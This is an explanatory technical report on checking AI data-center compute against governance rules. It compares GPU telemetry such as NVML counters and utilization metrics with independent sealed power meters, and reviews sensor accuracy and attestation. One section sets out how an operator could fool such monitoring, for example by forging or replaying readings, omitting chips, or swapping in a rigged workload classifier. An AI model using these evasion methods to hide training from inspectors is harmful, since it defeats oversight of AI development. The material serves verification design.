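# Operator-reported accelerator telemetry and independently installed sealed meters: verifying how AI data centers use their chips

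## What is being checked, and by which instruments

Compute verification means establishing, from outside, what the chips in an AI data center have been doing. Some proposed and past rules limit how much computation a developer may put into an AI model, or require the developer to report large projects. Under such rules, the operator (the company or state body that runs the data center) first declares how many chips it used, for how many hours, and for what kind of work. An outside inspectorate then has to decide whether to believe the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the problem in its simplest form. The operator states what a chip runs, and the inspectorate, which does not trust the statement, must check that the chip runs nothing else. Many papers call the operator the "prover" and the inspectorate the "verifier", terms borrowed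 from computer security.

An accelerator is a chip for AI arithmetic, most commonly a graphics processing unit (GPU). Developers use accelerators mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a large body of data in batches and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference applies a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part.

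Every operation on a chip switches transistors, which takes energy, so an electricity meter can provide evidence about computation. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine takes in energy. An accelerator that draws 700 W for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) expresses the energy entering a machine as the number of operations times the energy used per operation, plus an overhead for idling, cooling and moving data. Kilowatt-hours do not convert directly into FLOP because the energy per operation varies with the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

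### Three questions about the chips

An inspectorate may want to know whether the operator has undeclared chips, how much computation the declared chips performed, and whether that computation was training or something else. Each question needs different evidence, and an instrument that is useful for one can be useless for another.

Finding undeclared chips mostly means tracing hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer following chips along their narrow supply chain to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A meter in a declared building cannot detect chips at an undeclared site. It may well detect a rack missing from the operator's list in the same building, provided that the rack's current passes through the meter. The size at which a hidden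 cluster becomes a violation depends on the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty, which no state has adopted, that would forbid concentrations of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

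Rules on the amount of computation usually set a threshold in FLOP. U.S. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). It took effect in October 2023, and the government rescinded it in January 2025. The far stricter draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

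Checking a total against such a threshold is hard because a chip can be busy without getting much done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an accelerator's utilization, the share of its theoretical peak that it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%. They propose that the inspectorate estimate all the computation the chips did, subtract the declared work it has confirmed, and check whether the remainder is large enough to hide a violation.

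An inspectorate enforcing the draft treaty would also need to check the kind of work being done, because the treaty would leave inference on existing models lawful. Even with an exact count of operations, it would need to tell training from inference. The two differ physically. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide a training step into a forward pass, in which the model produces an output, a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari put the backward pass at roughly twice the FLOP of a forward pass. The optimizer update tends to appear as a short quiet interval in the chip's current, probably because the chip is then waiting on its memory.

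Baker and colleagues use a similar division and conclude from it that an operator that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. Even very accurate measurement of declared chips is therefore of little use if undeclared ones are easy to hide. They also mention a case this rule of thumb misses, in which an operator cheats a little on several checks at once and the small violations add up to a large one.

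### Telemetry and sealed meters

Telemetry is the readings that chips and servers report about themselves. On NVIDIA GPUs, the usual source is the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a software interface to the chip's built-in counters. Rahman and Tajdari collect nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic into and out of the chip. Collecting them requires no new equipment and does not measurably slow the work. The readings also contain no model weights or training data, which operators may want to keep secret.

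A sealed meter belongs to the inspectorate and sits in an enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened or altered it. It may be an ordinary electricity meter on a building's supply, or a current probe, which clamps around a cable and measures the current without cutting into the circuit. Kimpson clamped such a probe around the power cable of a single GPU and sampled it about 200,000 times a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp sampled 10 million times a second. The probe measures one quantity instead of nine, but far more often. Neither study tested a seal. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp say that a real deployment would need its own tamper resistance.

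An instrument's reading can be accurate, meaning close to the true value, without being independent, meaning that the operator could not have chosen it. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power figures reported by one desktop GPU with those from a plug-in household meter over 49 workloads. This tested the accuracy of the GPU's readings but not their independence, because the researchers ran both the computer and the meter and had no reason to falsify either. In a data center, the operator's own software reads the counters and passes them on. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such software could report values that no sensor produced, or replay the readings of an approved job while a hidden one runs. Neither a more accurate sensor nor a better program for analyzing its output would protect against this.

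Kimpson's probe is a worse power meter than the counter inside the chip. It responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 cycles a second, and it has no voltage channel, so it cannot measure how many watts the GPU is drawing. But under Kimpson's assumptions the operator has no way to write the probe's output, and that may matter more to an inspectorate than a wattage reading.

A sensor inside the chip would be as independent as one outside it if the operator could not interfere anywhere between the sensor and the inspectorate's records. Kimpson and colleagues say this would require tamper-resistant circuits for reading the counters, and monitoring firmware whose identity the chip can attest (confirm in a signed statement). They say neither exists yet. A meter outside the chip avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require physical access to the machines and probably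 a continuous presence on site.

Independent metering also has a limit, because a trustworthy reading of 7 megawatts establishes how much power flowed but not what the operator used it for. Kimpson and colleagues assume the inspectorate has a perfect meter that nobody can forge, and still conclude that power measurements alone constrain hidden computation only weakly. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat analog sensors such as power meters as part of one layer among six.

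### The nuclear precedent

The practice of having operators keep accounts and inspectors test them comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert uranium and plutonium from civil use to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, provides for "independent measurements and observations" by the agency and for instruments at "certain strategic points", so that inspectors need not watch everything. Some of these are key measurement points, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines as locations where nuclear material is in a form that allows its flow or stock to be measured, such as the inputs, outputs and stores of an accounting area. The equivalent in a data center is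 a metering point on the site supply, the feed to a hall, the feed to a rack, or the cable to a single chip. Inspectors and plant operators sometimes share instruments, and Tolk and Zendel (2009) warn in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* that this can put the independence of the agency's conclusions in doubt.

The analogy with nuclear accounting fails in one respect, because electricity cannot be measured again after it is used. In a nuclear accounting area, the operator must be able to measure what goes in and out and to determine what is physically there. The operator periodically takes stock and compares the result with the books, and the difference is the "material unaccounted for". A data center turns its electricity into heat as it arrives, so if a meter was off for an hour, no later visit can recover that hour's consumption from the electricity itself. Inspectors can still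 recount the chips at any time. The 1972 template lets safeguards on material lapse once the agency determines that the plant has consumed it, but an inspectorate monitoring computation needs to know about the consumption itself.

### Who might cheat

How much a reading is worth depends on who might want to falsify it, and papers in this field make quite different assumptions.

The least powerful adversary is a cloud customer that rents accelerators and wants to train a model without the cloud provider noticing. Rahman and Tajdari assume this customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers. The customer cannot alter the provider's telemetry, so if the provider is honest, the telemetry is independent of the customer. But the customer can change the work so that the readings resemble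 those of a permitted job, or split a training run among several providers so that the amount each one sees is below the reporting threshold.

That is no longer true when the adversary is an operator with full control of its software. The operator owns the machines, schedules the work and runs the programs that collect the readings, so it can disguise the work, falsify the telemetry, or both. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results carry over to this case only if the hardware prevents the operator from disabling or altering the counters and from feeding synthetic readings to the monitor. Kimpson's experiment assumes the same kind of operator, which controls everything on the GPU but cannot reach the probe. A sealed meter has its greatest advantage over telemetry against this kind of operator.

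A state can go further and alter the hardware. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat to an international agreement, and Baker and colleagues note that an inspectorate may distrust the companies that design and manufacture the chips. A chip's signed statement proves little if the state being inspected helped make the chip. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) assumes that both the host computer and the GPU may be untrustworthy, and looks for signs of use in timing and memory behavior without relying on trusted firmware or the vendor's counters.

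The meter also becomes a target for tampering. For nuclear instruments, Tolk and Zendel describe an assumed adversary called the "National Level Threat". It knows everything about the equipment except the passwords and secret keys, can probably obtain a copy to practice on, and can make exact counterfeits of an enclosure it damaged while tampering. It also has complete access to every cable outside the sealed enclosures. An inspectorate preparing for this adversary cannot assume that the operator is unable to reach the probe, and has to find ways to prevent it.

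### A running example

An imaginary data center has 10,000 accelerators, each rated at 700 W. At full load the chips draw 7 megawatts (MW). The other server components, the network and the cooling draw another 3 MW, so a meter at the site supply reads 10 MW. These figures are illustrative.

In a cost estimate, Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 at full utilization performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they note that training commonly achieves around half of the theoretical peak. If the 10,000 accelerators match that, the site performs about 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. It would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in 17 minutes. Reaching 10²⁴, the threshold for the proposed ban, would take 28 hours and, at full load, about 280 megawatt-hours from the site supply. Reaching the 10²⁶ threshold of the old U.S. reporting rule would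 take nearly four months.

The site meter is poorly suited to detecting small clusters. Sixteen accelerators, the most the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the site meter's reading. A 1% error in that reading is 100 kilowatts, about what 140 accelerators draw.

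## Reading chip and server telemetry: what the numbers measure

Even when the operator is honest and nobody has tampered with the machines, telemetry can mislead inspectors who take its labels literally. A figure labeled "power" may be an average over the past second, or over only 25 of the past 100 milliseconds. A chip at "100% utilization" may be doing about 1% of the arithmetic it can do.

### One power reading, from sensor to report

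Most NVIDIA cards of the past decade measure power using a shunt resistor, a part with a very small, known resistance that carries the card's supply current. The voltage across the resistor is proportional to the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power in watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found these resistors on the circuit board, along with a chip that monitors the current. The reading covers the whole board, including its memory.

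The card averages its power measurements before reporting them. Yang and colleagues tested how it does this by running a load that alternated between high and low power every 100 milliseconds (ms). On an RTX 3090, a gaming card, the reported power stayed flat at the halfway level, as expected if each reading averages the full 100 ms. On an A100, a data-center accelerator, the reported power rose and fell. They worked out that the A100 produces a new reading every 100 ms but averages only 25 ms of that time, so its readings miss 75% of the running time. When they ran the same 325 ms program four times in a row, the reported power ranged from 80 W to 200 W. The H100 has an "instant" reading with the same 25 ms window and a default reading that averages over one second.

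The driver, the software that connects the operating system to the GPU, then publishes the figure. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages that run without a common clock: the sensor measures, the driver publishes the latest value, and a program reads it. Reading a value does not trigger a new measurement. If a program reads more often than the driver publishes, it gets repeated values, so a log with a hundred entries a second may contain only ten measurements a second.

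A driver update can also change what the power reading measures. Yang and colleagues found that on many NVIDIA Ampere cards, the default reading was a one-second average in drivers released before March 2023, a 100 ms average in version 530, and a one-second average again in later versions. An inspectorate comparing logs from before and after such an update could mistake the change in averaging for a change in the chips' workload.

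Programs read the value through NVML or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that is built on NVML, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, found a large difference between the two. They trained 500 image-recognition networks on an H100 and queried nvidia-smi ten times a second. An epoch (one pass through the training data) lasted 11.8 seconds on average and should have yielded about 118 readings, but 39% of epochs yielded ten or fewer. The energy figures for single epochs had a correlation of only 0.64 with those from an external meter. In a smaller follow-up that called NVML directly, the correlation was 0.99.

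Finally, the operator's collector stores the readings, often at long intervals. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, logged 208 H100s in a university cluster once a minute for four weeks. A collector that saves the default one-second average once a minute covers one second in sixty. Wassermann and colleagues avoided this loss by using a different counter, a running total of energy. As Joule Profiler's *Metrics* describes it, the counter holds the millijoules a GPU has consumed since the driver loaded or the counter was last reset. The average power between two readings is then

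P = (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where E is the energy total and t the time. If the total rises by 36,000 joules in a minute, the chip drew 600 W on average, however much its power varied in between.

McDaniel and colleagues compared the built-in power average on AMD's MI250X accelerator with power calculated from its energy counter, using one-second bursts of work with one-second pauses. The built-in average took a few seconds to climb from idle to full power, so it never showed a whole burst. The calculated power followed each burst within a few milliseconds. For an inspectorate that wants daily or monthly totals, the energy counter is the better source on both makers' chips, although gaps in sampling leave the total incomplete.

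### The main counters

Besides power and energy, NVML reports several other quantities. Most have plain names, but some are easy to misread.

| Counter | What it measures | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Watts for the whole board, usually an average | The averaging window varies with the chip and driver |
| Energy | Running total in millijoules | Restarts from zero when the driver reloads |
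| Temperature | Degrees at a sensor on the card | Lags behind the load and depends on the cooling |
| Clock speeds | Cycles per second of the processor and memory | A fast clock does not mean that the chip is working |
| Memory used | Memory that programs have reserved | Programs may reserve memory and leave it idle |
| PCIe traffic | Bytes per second to and from the rest of the server | An average that hides short bursts |
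| NVLink traffic | Bytes per second over direct links between GPUs | Also an average |
| Memory utilization | Share of time in which memory was being read or written | Not the share of memory that is full |
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which any work was running | Not the share of the chip's capacity in use |

Of these measurements, GPU utilization causes the most trouble because it does not show how much of the chip is in use. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, a reference page for programmers, defines it as the percentage of time in which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU", measured over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second. A kernel is a piece of a program that runs on the GPU. An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that carry out its calculations. A kernel that runs continuously on one SM and leaves the other 107 idle produces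 a reading of 100%.

NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centers, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), offers more informative activity counters. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines SM activity as the fraction of time in which an SM had work assigned to it, averaged over all the SMs. The one-SM kernel would score about 0.9%. NVIDIA gives the example of a kernel that occupies a fifth of the SMs all the time, which scores 20%. Using all the SMs for a fifth of the time would give the same score. An SM waiting for data from memory counts as active, so even a high score does not prove that the SMs are calculating.

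Tensor activity, the fraction of clock cycles in which a chip's tensor cores were active, is closer to what an inspectorate wants to know. Tensor cores are the circuits for the matrix multiplications that dominate AI work. In NVIDIA's sample output from a test program that runs only these multiplications, an A100 had tensor activity of about 93% and performed about 253 trillion operations a second, or 81% of its rated peak of 312 trillion. The two percentages can differ because tensor activity measures a share of cycles, and the number of cycles per second changes. McDaniel and colleagues found that chips in the Frontier supercomputer averaged 1,240 MHz during a demanding benchmark, well below their peak of 1,700 MHz, because they had reached their power limit.

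Changing clock speeds can distort the activity counters in another way. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, similar counters have been available through NVML, without DCGM. Wassermann and colleagues noticed that SM utilization sometimes exceeded GPU utilization, which should be impossible if both are shares of the same time. They found that this happens because SM utilization is a share of clock cycles rather than time, and an idle chip may run at a lower clock speed. On three test applications, the raw SM figures differed from a detailed profiler's by an average of 28 percentage points. Correcting for clock speed reduced the difference to 2.3 points.

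An honest operator's DCGM logs will also contain gaps and estimates. Some older GPUs cannot collect every activity counter at once, so DCGM switches between groups of counters and estimates the values in between. If an engineer needs the counter hardware for a debugging tool, DCGM has to pause and returns blanks until somebody resumes it. Blanks alone are therefore not evidence of concealment, though an inspectorate would want to check them against maintenance records.

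### Two jobs at 100%

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured how far utilization can depart from useful work. They trained language models on six kinds of GPU and varied the batch size, the number of text sequences that the GPU processes together. For each run they calculated the model FLOPs utilization (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second.

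Baker and colleagues use "utilization" to mean model FLOP utilization (MFU). No counter on the chip measures MFU. Calculating it requires knowing which model is running and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it processes per second. An inspectorate would have to take both from the operator's declaration or establish them separately.

On AMD's MI210, the built-in utilization counter read 100% at every batch size. Average MFU, the share of the chip's rated peak used for useful operations, was 1.2% with one sequence at a time and 44.3% with 128. At a rated peak of 181 trillion operations a second, those figures correspond to about 2 trillion and 80 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.9 × 10¹⁷ and 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over a day. The utilization logs for the two jobs would be identical. Power draw differed, but it only doubled, from 72 W to 148 W, while the arithmetic rose 37-fold. With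 a single sequence, memory speed limits the job, and the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

The NVIDIA cards were less extreme, with utilization between 40% and 55% for one sequence and leveling off near 90% for larger batches. But on the A100, MFU rose about 70-fold over the same range of batch sizes, from 0.4% to 28.1%. An inspectorate that estimated computation by multiplying chip-hours by GPU utilization could be wrong by a factor of tens.

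Newer activity counters, such as SM utilization, track power more closely than the utilization figure from nvidia-smi. In their four weeks of data from H100s, Wassermann and colleagues found a correlation with power of 0.95 for SM utilization and 0.79 for the nvidia-smi figure. The cluster was running ordinary research jobs, so the result covers a realistic mixture of work. Because SM utilization and power are so closely correlated, each can be used to some extent to check the other. For example, a chip with high SM utilization and very low power would be unusual.

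### Readings from the server and the rack

Chips report their own power, and many servers also report the power of the whole machine. The server's reading comes from a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main board that monitors the machine independently of its operating system. Kocher and colleagues put the usual rate at one reading every five minutes, which is enough for a steady load but would miss most short changes.

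The Cray servers that McDaniel and colleagues studied have a faster system, which refreshes every 100 ms and gives separate figures for the server and for each accelerator. Product testing found it accurate to within 5% on the type of server used in Frontier and within 1% on a newer type. Two of the newer server's four accelerators share supply lines with network cards, so their figures include a constant 30 W unrelated to computation, which McDaniel and colleagues subtracted. An inspectorate needs wiring diagrams as well as readings to make such corrections.

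Server power supplies can report their input and output power, which differ by the amount lost in conversion. One level up, a power distribution unit feeds the machines in a rack. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) lists metered power distribution units among the ways to track whole servers or clusters. These units are physically separate from the chips, but the operator normally owns them and they report over its network, so for an inspectorate they count as telemetry rather than independent meters.

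Server and rack readings include power consumption that the chips do not report. Kocher and colleagues measured the power draw of a server with four H100s from outside and subtracted the power its processors, memory and GPUs reported. When the server was idle, 783 W remained. When they stressed the processors and memory, the remainder rose to 941 W. Fans, network cards and losses in the power supplies probably contribute to it. Because the remainder changes with the load, an inspectorate cannot measure it once on an idle machine and treat it as fixed.

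### Comparisons with external meters

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of NVIDIA's power sensors, covering more than 70 GPUs, from the oldest that report power to the H100. They had physical access to about 20 of them, and on those they put a meter between the power supply and the card and recorded 5,000 readings a second. Under steady load, the card's reading plotted against the meter's was an almost perfectly straight line, but with the wrong slope. The error was therefore proportional to power, within ±5% on most cards, rather than the fixed ±5 W in NVIDIA's documentation. At 700 W, a 5% error is 35 W. The size and direction of the error varied from card to card with no clear pattern by model or maker, probably because the resistors varied.

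Short or fluctuating jobs also introduced timing errors. When Yang and colleagues ran nine real workloads once each and used the reported energy without correction, the average error was 39%. Repeating each workload, varying the delays between runs and discarding the first readings reduced it to 4.9%, about what the resistors alone would cause. Timing errors matter little for a training run that lasts weeks, because the sampled moments will usually be representative of the rest, but they matter more when comparing telemetry with a meter second by second.

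*PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) presents an external meter that takes 20,000 readings a second and fits inside a server. The team ran a two-second test load on two workstation cards, an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada and an AMD W7700, and compared the cards' own readings with the meter's. NVIDIA's "instant" reading agreed reasonably well with the meter on the level of power, but it updated only about ten times a second and missed the brief dips between phases of the calculation. NVIDIA's averaged reading was too slow to measure the job's energy at all. The AMD card's readings matched the meter closely. Sensor quality therefore depends on the product, so an inspectorate could not apply one maker's error figure to another's cards.

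For the H100, Kocher and colleagues connected a calibrated laboratory analyzer, with an error of about 0.1%, to the server's four power supplies. Readings from nvidia-smi were consistently lower than the analyzer's. For training on one GPU, the median energy was 67 watt-hours and the median discrepancy was 8.3 watt-hours, or about 12%. For training on all four GPUs, the medians were 132 and 12.2 watt-hours, a discrepancy of about 9%.

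These percentages probably overstate the error of the H100's sensor. The analyzer measured the whole server, so Kocher and colleagues estimated the GPUs' consumption by subtracting the reported power of the processors and memory, plus 811 W for everything else. They describe the 811 W as a lower bound, and subtracting too little makes the estimate too high. With one GPU drawing between 146 W and 305 W, a 12% discrepancy is 18 to 38 W, which an error of a few percent in the 811 W would fully account for.

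McDaniel and colleagues found a similar gap on Frontier, where readings from inside the accelerator package were about 9% below those from the server's board. They attribute the gap mainly to the board's sensors sitting before a large step-down in voltage, which is expected to lose 5% to 10% of the power. Both readings can therefore be accurate.

None of these comparisons included a data-center accelerator from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Rahman and Tajdari checked a Blackwell desktop card, the RTX 5080, against a household meter, but a result for one gaming card does not establish how accurate the telemetry is for chips in a large AI cluster.

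### A 5% error at 7 megawatts

Suppose every accelerator in the imaginary data center reports 5% less power than it draws. The 10,000 chips draw 7 MW, but their telemetry adds up to 6.65 MW. The missing 350 kW is what 500 accelerators draw at full load. At the rate assumed earlier, 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, 500 accelerators would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. An inspectorate that had only the telemetry total and an accurate meter reading could not tell whether the gap came from inaccurate resistors or from 500 chips missing from the operator's list.

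If the errors are independent, the total error is much smaller. If each card's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5% and +5%, the standard deviation for one card is 2.9%, or about 20 W. For the sum of 10,000 cards, it is 20 W × √10,000, or 2 kilowatts, about the draw of three accelerators. Yang and colleagues caution that errors may average out over many cards but are not guaranteed to. Cards from one production batch could share a bias, and a difference in where the sensors sit affects every card in the same direction. A 9% gap like the one on Frontier would amount to 630 kilowatts here, the draw of 900 accelerators.

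Calibration can remove much of a shared error. Each card's readings lie on a straight line, so Yang and colleagues could correct them with a slope and an offset, which brought the remaining energy error close to zero. The inspectorate would have to obtain the slope and offset with its own instrument, at least for a random sample of the cards.

### Many channels at little cost

Despite these errors, telemetry provides information that no power meter can. A meter on the feed to a hall gives one total, while ten thousand accelerators that each report nine quantities every second produce 90,000 numbers a second. A chip drawing moderate power might be multiplying matrices at a reduced rate or waiting on its memory, and tensor activity and memory activity together distinguish the two. NVLink traffic can show that a group of chips is exchanging data and may be working on one job. Programs that try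 to recognize training from NVML readings depend on such combinations of measurements.

Telemetry also ties each reading to a particular chip, so an inspectorate can compare it with the job the operator says that chip ran. NVIDIA recommends identifying GPUs by a permanent identifier or their bus address, because the numbering (GPU 0, GPU 1 and so on) can change when a server restarts. Some readings, however, cover more than one component. The MI250X gives one power reading for two processors. On NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a GPU and a conventional processor in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading covered both.

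*On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025) cites cost as one reason to prefer built-in sensors to external meters. The parts for one PowerSensor3 cost less than €100, so equipping 10,000 accelerators would cost less than €1 million in parts. That is small compared with the price of the chips, but someone would also have to open every server and install a modified connector for each card.

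McDaniel and colleagues measured an overhead below 1%, even when sampling many sensors at high speed, provided that each server set aside processor cores for the task. More detailed monitoring adds far more overhead. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that identifies AI workloads with a profiler, a tool that examines each kernel separately, and put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%. At that overhead, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

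## Testing whether telemetry can be trusted

The errors described so far can occur when everyone is honest, but an operator can also falsify readings deliberately. A power reading passes from the sensor through the card's firmware (the low-level software that runs on the device), the driver, NVML, the operator's collecting program and the network before it reaches the inspectorate. The operator, unlike a cloud customer, controls most of this chain and can falsify the reading at several points.

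### How a report can be false

The simplest way to falsify telemetry is to invent the numbers. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues note that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. An inspectorate can catch carelessly invented numbers by checking the power readings against SM activity and against the growth of the energy counter, but an operator that has studied its own chips can produce numbers that pass these checks. An independent power meter makes this harder, because the invented power readings must then add up to the power the chips actually draw. But the operator could still report power truthfully, so that the total matches the meter, and invent the other readings, such as tensor activity and memory traffic, to make training look like inference.

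Replayed readings come from a real chip doing an approved job, so they pass every test of internal consistency. The inspectorate can expose a replay by sending a random number, called a nonce or challenge, and accepting only a signed report that contains it. A recording from yesterday cannot contain a number the inspectorate chose today. But an operator that controls the signing program can attach today's number to yesterday's readings, so the check works only if the same protected component takes the reading and signs the reply.

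An operator can also leave chips out. If the imaginary data center reports on 9,900 of its 10,000 accelerators, every reading it sends may be correct. The missing 100 draw 70 kilowatts at full load, 0.7% of the site's power. Chips can also be omitted by accident. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the documentation for a GPU monitoring service, describe a fault in which the monitoring program failed to send its initial inventory of a server because NVML could not see one of the GPUs. The corrected version reports the GPUs it can see. That suits a maintenance engineer, but an inspectorate would want an alarm about the missing one. Inspectors can expose omissions by counting the chips on a visit and comparing their permanent identifiers with those in the reports. An operator could still hide chips by buying them outside the tracked supply chain and keeping them where inspectors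 do not go.

Chips can also disappear from the reports for a few hours at a time. NVIDIA's monitoring program runs on the operator's servers, and NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide for administrators, explains how to stop and restart it. The operator could blame maintenance for the gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Limiting unexplained gaps would be one way to apply that idea to telemetry.

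Genuine, current readings can still carry the wrong chip's name. An operator might submit one chip's inference readings under the names of two chips while the second chip trains a model. Mislabeling can also be accidental. An earlier release of NVIDIA's service reported duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 accelerators. If each chip signs its readings with its own key, relabeling them makes the signature invalid. To get around this, the operator would have to extract a key from a chip or forward the inspectorate's challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else. A signature does not show the signing chip's rack and slot, so inspectors would have to match keys to locations in person.

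Finally, the operator can replace the program that collects or interprets the readings instead of altering the readings themselves. Rahman and Tajdari give the example of a classifier that labels everything as inference. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its monitoring program, so anyone can check what the program is supposed to collect, but not which version a particular server is running. An inspectorate can run the interpreting program on its own computers, or require the server to prove which software it started. Neither measure would stop an adversary inside the inspectorate. In Rahman and Tajdari's worst case, a developer infiltrates the regulator, installs a classifier with a backdoor and also compromises the monitored hardware.

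### Three guarantees

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but when the operator controls all the software, this result holds only if hardware protects the telemetry. They list three guarantees the hardware would have to provide.

One is a tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, which would prevent the operator from inventing values. The monitoring program would take its readings from a protected part of the GPU's firmware, or through a chain of firmware in which each stage verifies the next before starting it. The operator's driver might still relay the readings, but it could no longer set their values.

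Another safeguard is an authenticated channel from the chip to the inspectorate. The chip would sign its telemetry with a key rooted in its hardware, and each signature would cover a fresh challenge, so an operator could neither substitute readings from a permitted job nor replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari also want to limit the rate of requests, presumably so that the operator cannot stockpile signed readings for later use.

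The remaining guarantee is secure boot. Before the monitor runs, the hardware would check the monitor's main program, the code that prepares the data and the classifier's weights against approved versions.

Even together, these guarantees would not expose a chip omitted from the telemetry, because a chip that sends nothing produces no invalid signature. They also do not help when an operator disguises the work itself, because the telemetry is then accurate and the inspectorate has to recognize the disguise.

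### One signed reading, step by step

Suppose the inspectorate wants a reading from accelerator number 4,217 in the imaginary data center, and that the accelerator provides all the protections just described. The inspectorate sends it a random number, c. A protected processor on the chip reads the counters and assembles a message:

m = (c, chip identity, firmware version, number of counter resets, energy total, power, tensor activity).

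The chip returns a message m with a signature, s = Sign(k, m), where k is a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that s belongs to m, but only the holder of k can produce a valid signature for a different message.

The inspectorate then checks that the chipmaker certified the public key as belonging to this chip, that the signature is valid, that c is the number it just sent, and that the firmware is an approved version. If all these checks pass, a holder of k signed these values after the inspectorate sent c, and nobody has changed them since. If k is still secret and the firmware works as intended, the values also came from the chip's counters.

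Signed readings may still be wrong. The power sensor sits on the circuit board, outside the processor that would do the signing, so an operator that physically altered the sensor would obtain a genuine signature on a false reading. The inspectorate could discover this by comparing the card's readings with those of a trusted meter, but not by examining the signature.

A single power reading covers at most one second, so the inspectorate would rely mainly on the difference between two signed energy totals. The message includes the number of counter resets because an unreported reset could hide consumption. Tensor activity would need its own running total to cover the time between challenges.

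### What current GPUs sign

Data-center GPUs already use a similar procedure, called attestation, but with different contents. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100 from patents, talks, source code and experiments.

During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts, unchangeable code in its boot memory loads and authenticates the firmware, and the chip derives a second key for signing reports. To check the chip, a verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from this second key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others. It then requests the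 signed report and compares the contents with reference values downloaded from another NVIDIA service.

The attestation report contains 64 records called "measurements". Each is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. If anyone alters the component, the fingerprint changes. These records are not readings of power or temperature. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every result that its attestation software returns, including the chip's model and identity, its firmware and driver versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is enabled and whether the nonce matches. The list does not include power, temperature or utilization.

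Attestation also does not cover all the software that handles the readings. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA driver. A reply explains that the GPU signs fingerprints of its own firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that attestation does not directly check the driver on the host computer. NVML readings pass through that driver, so a GPU could pass attestation while a modified driver reports false power figures.

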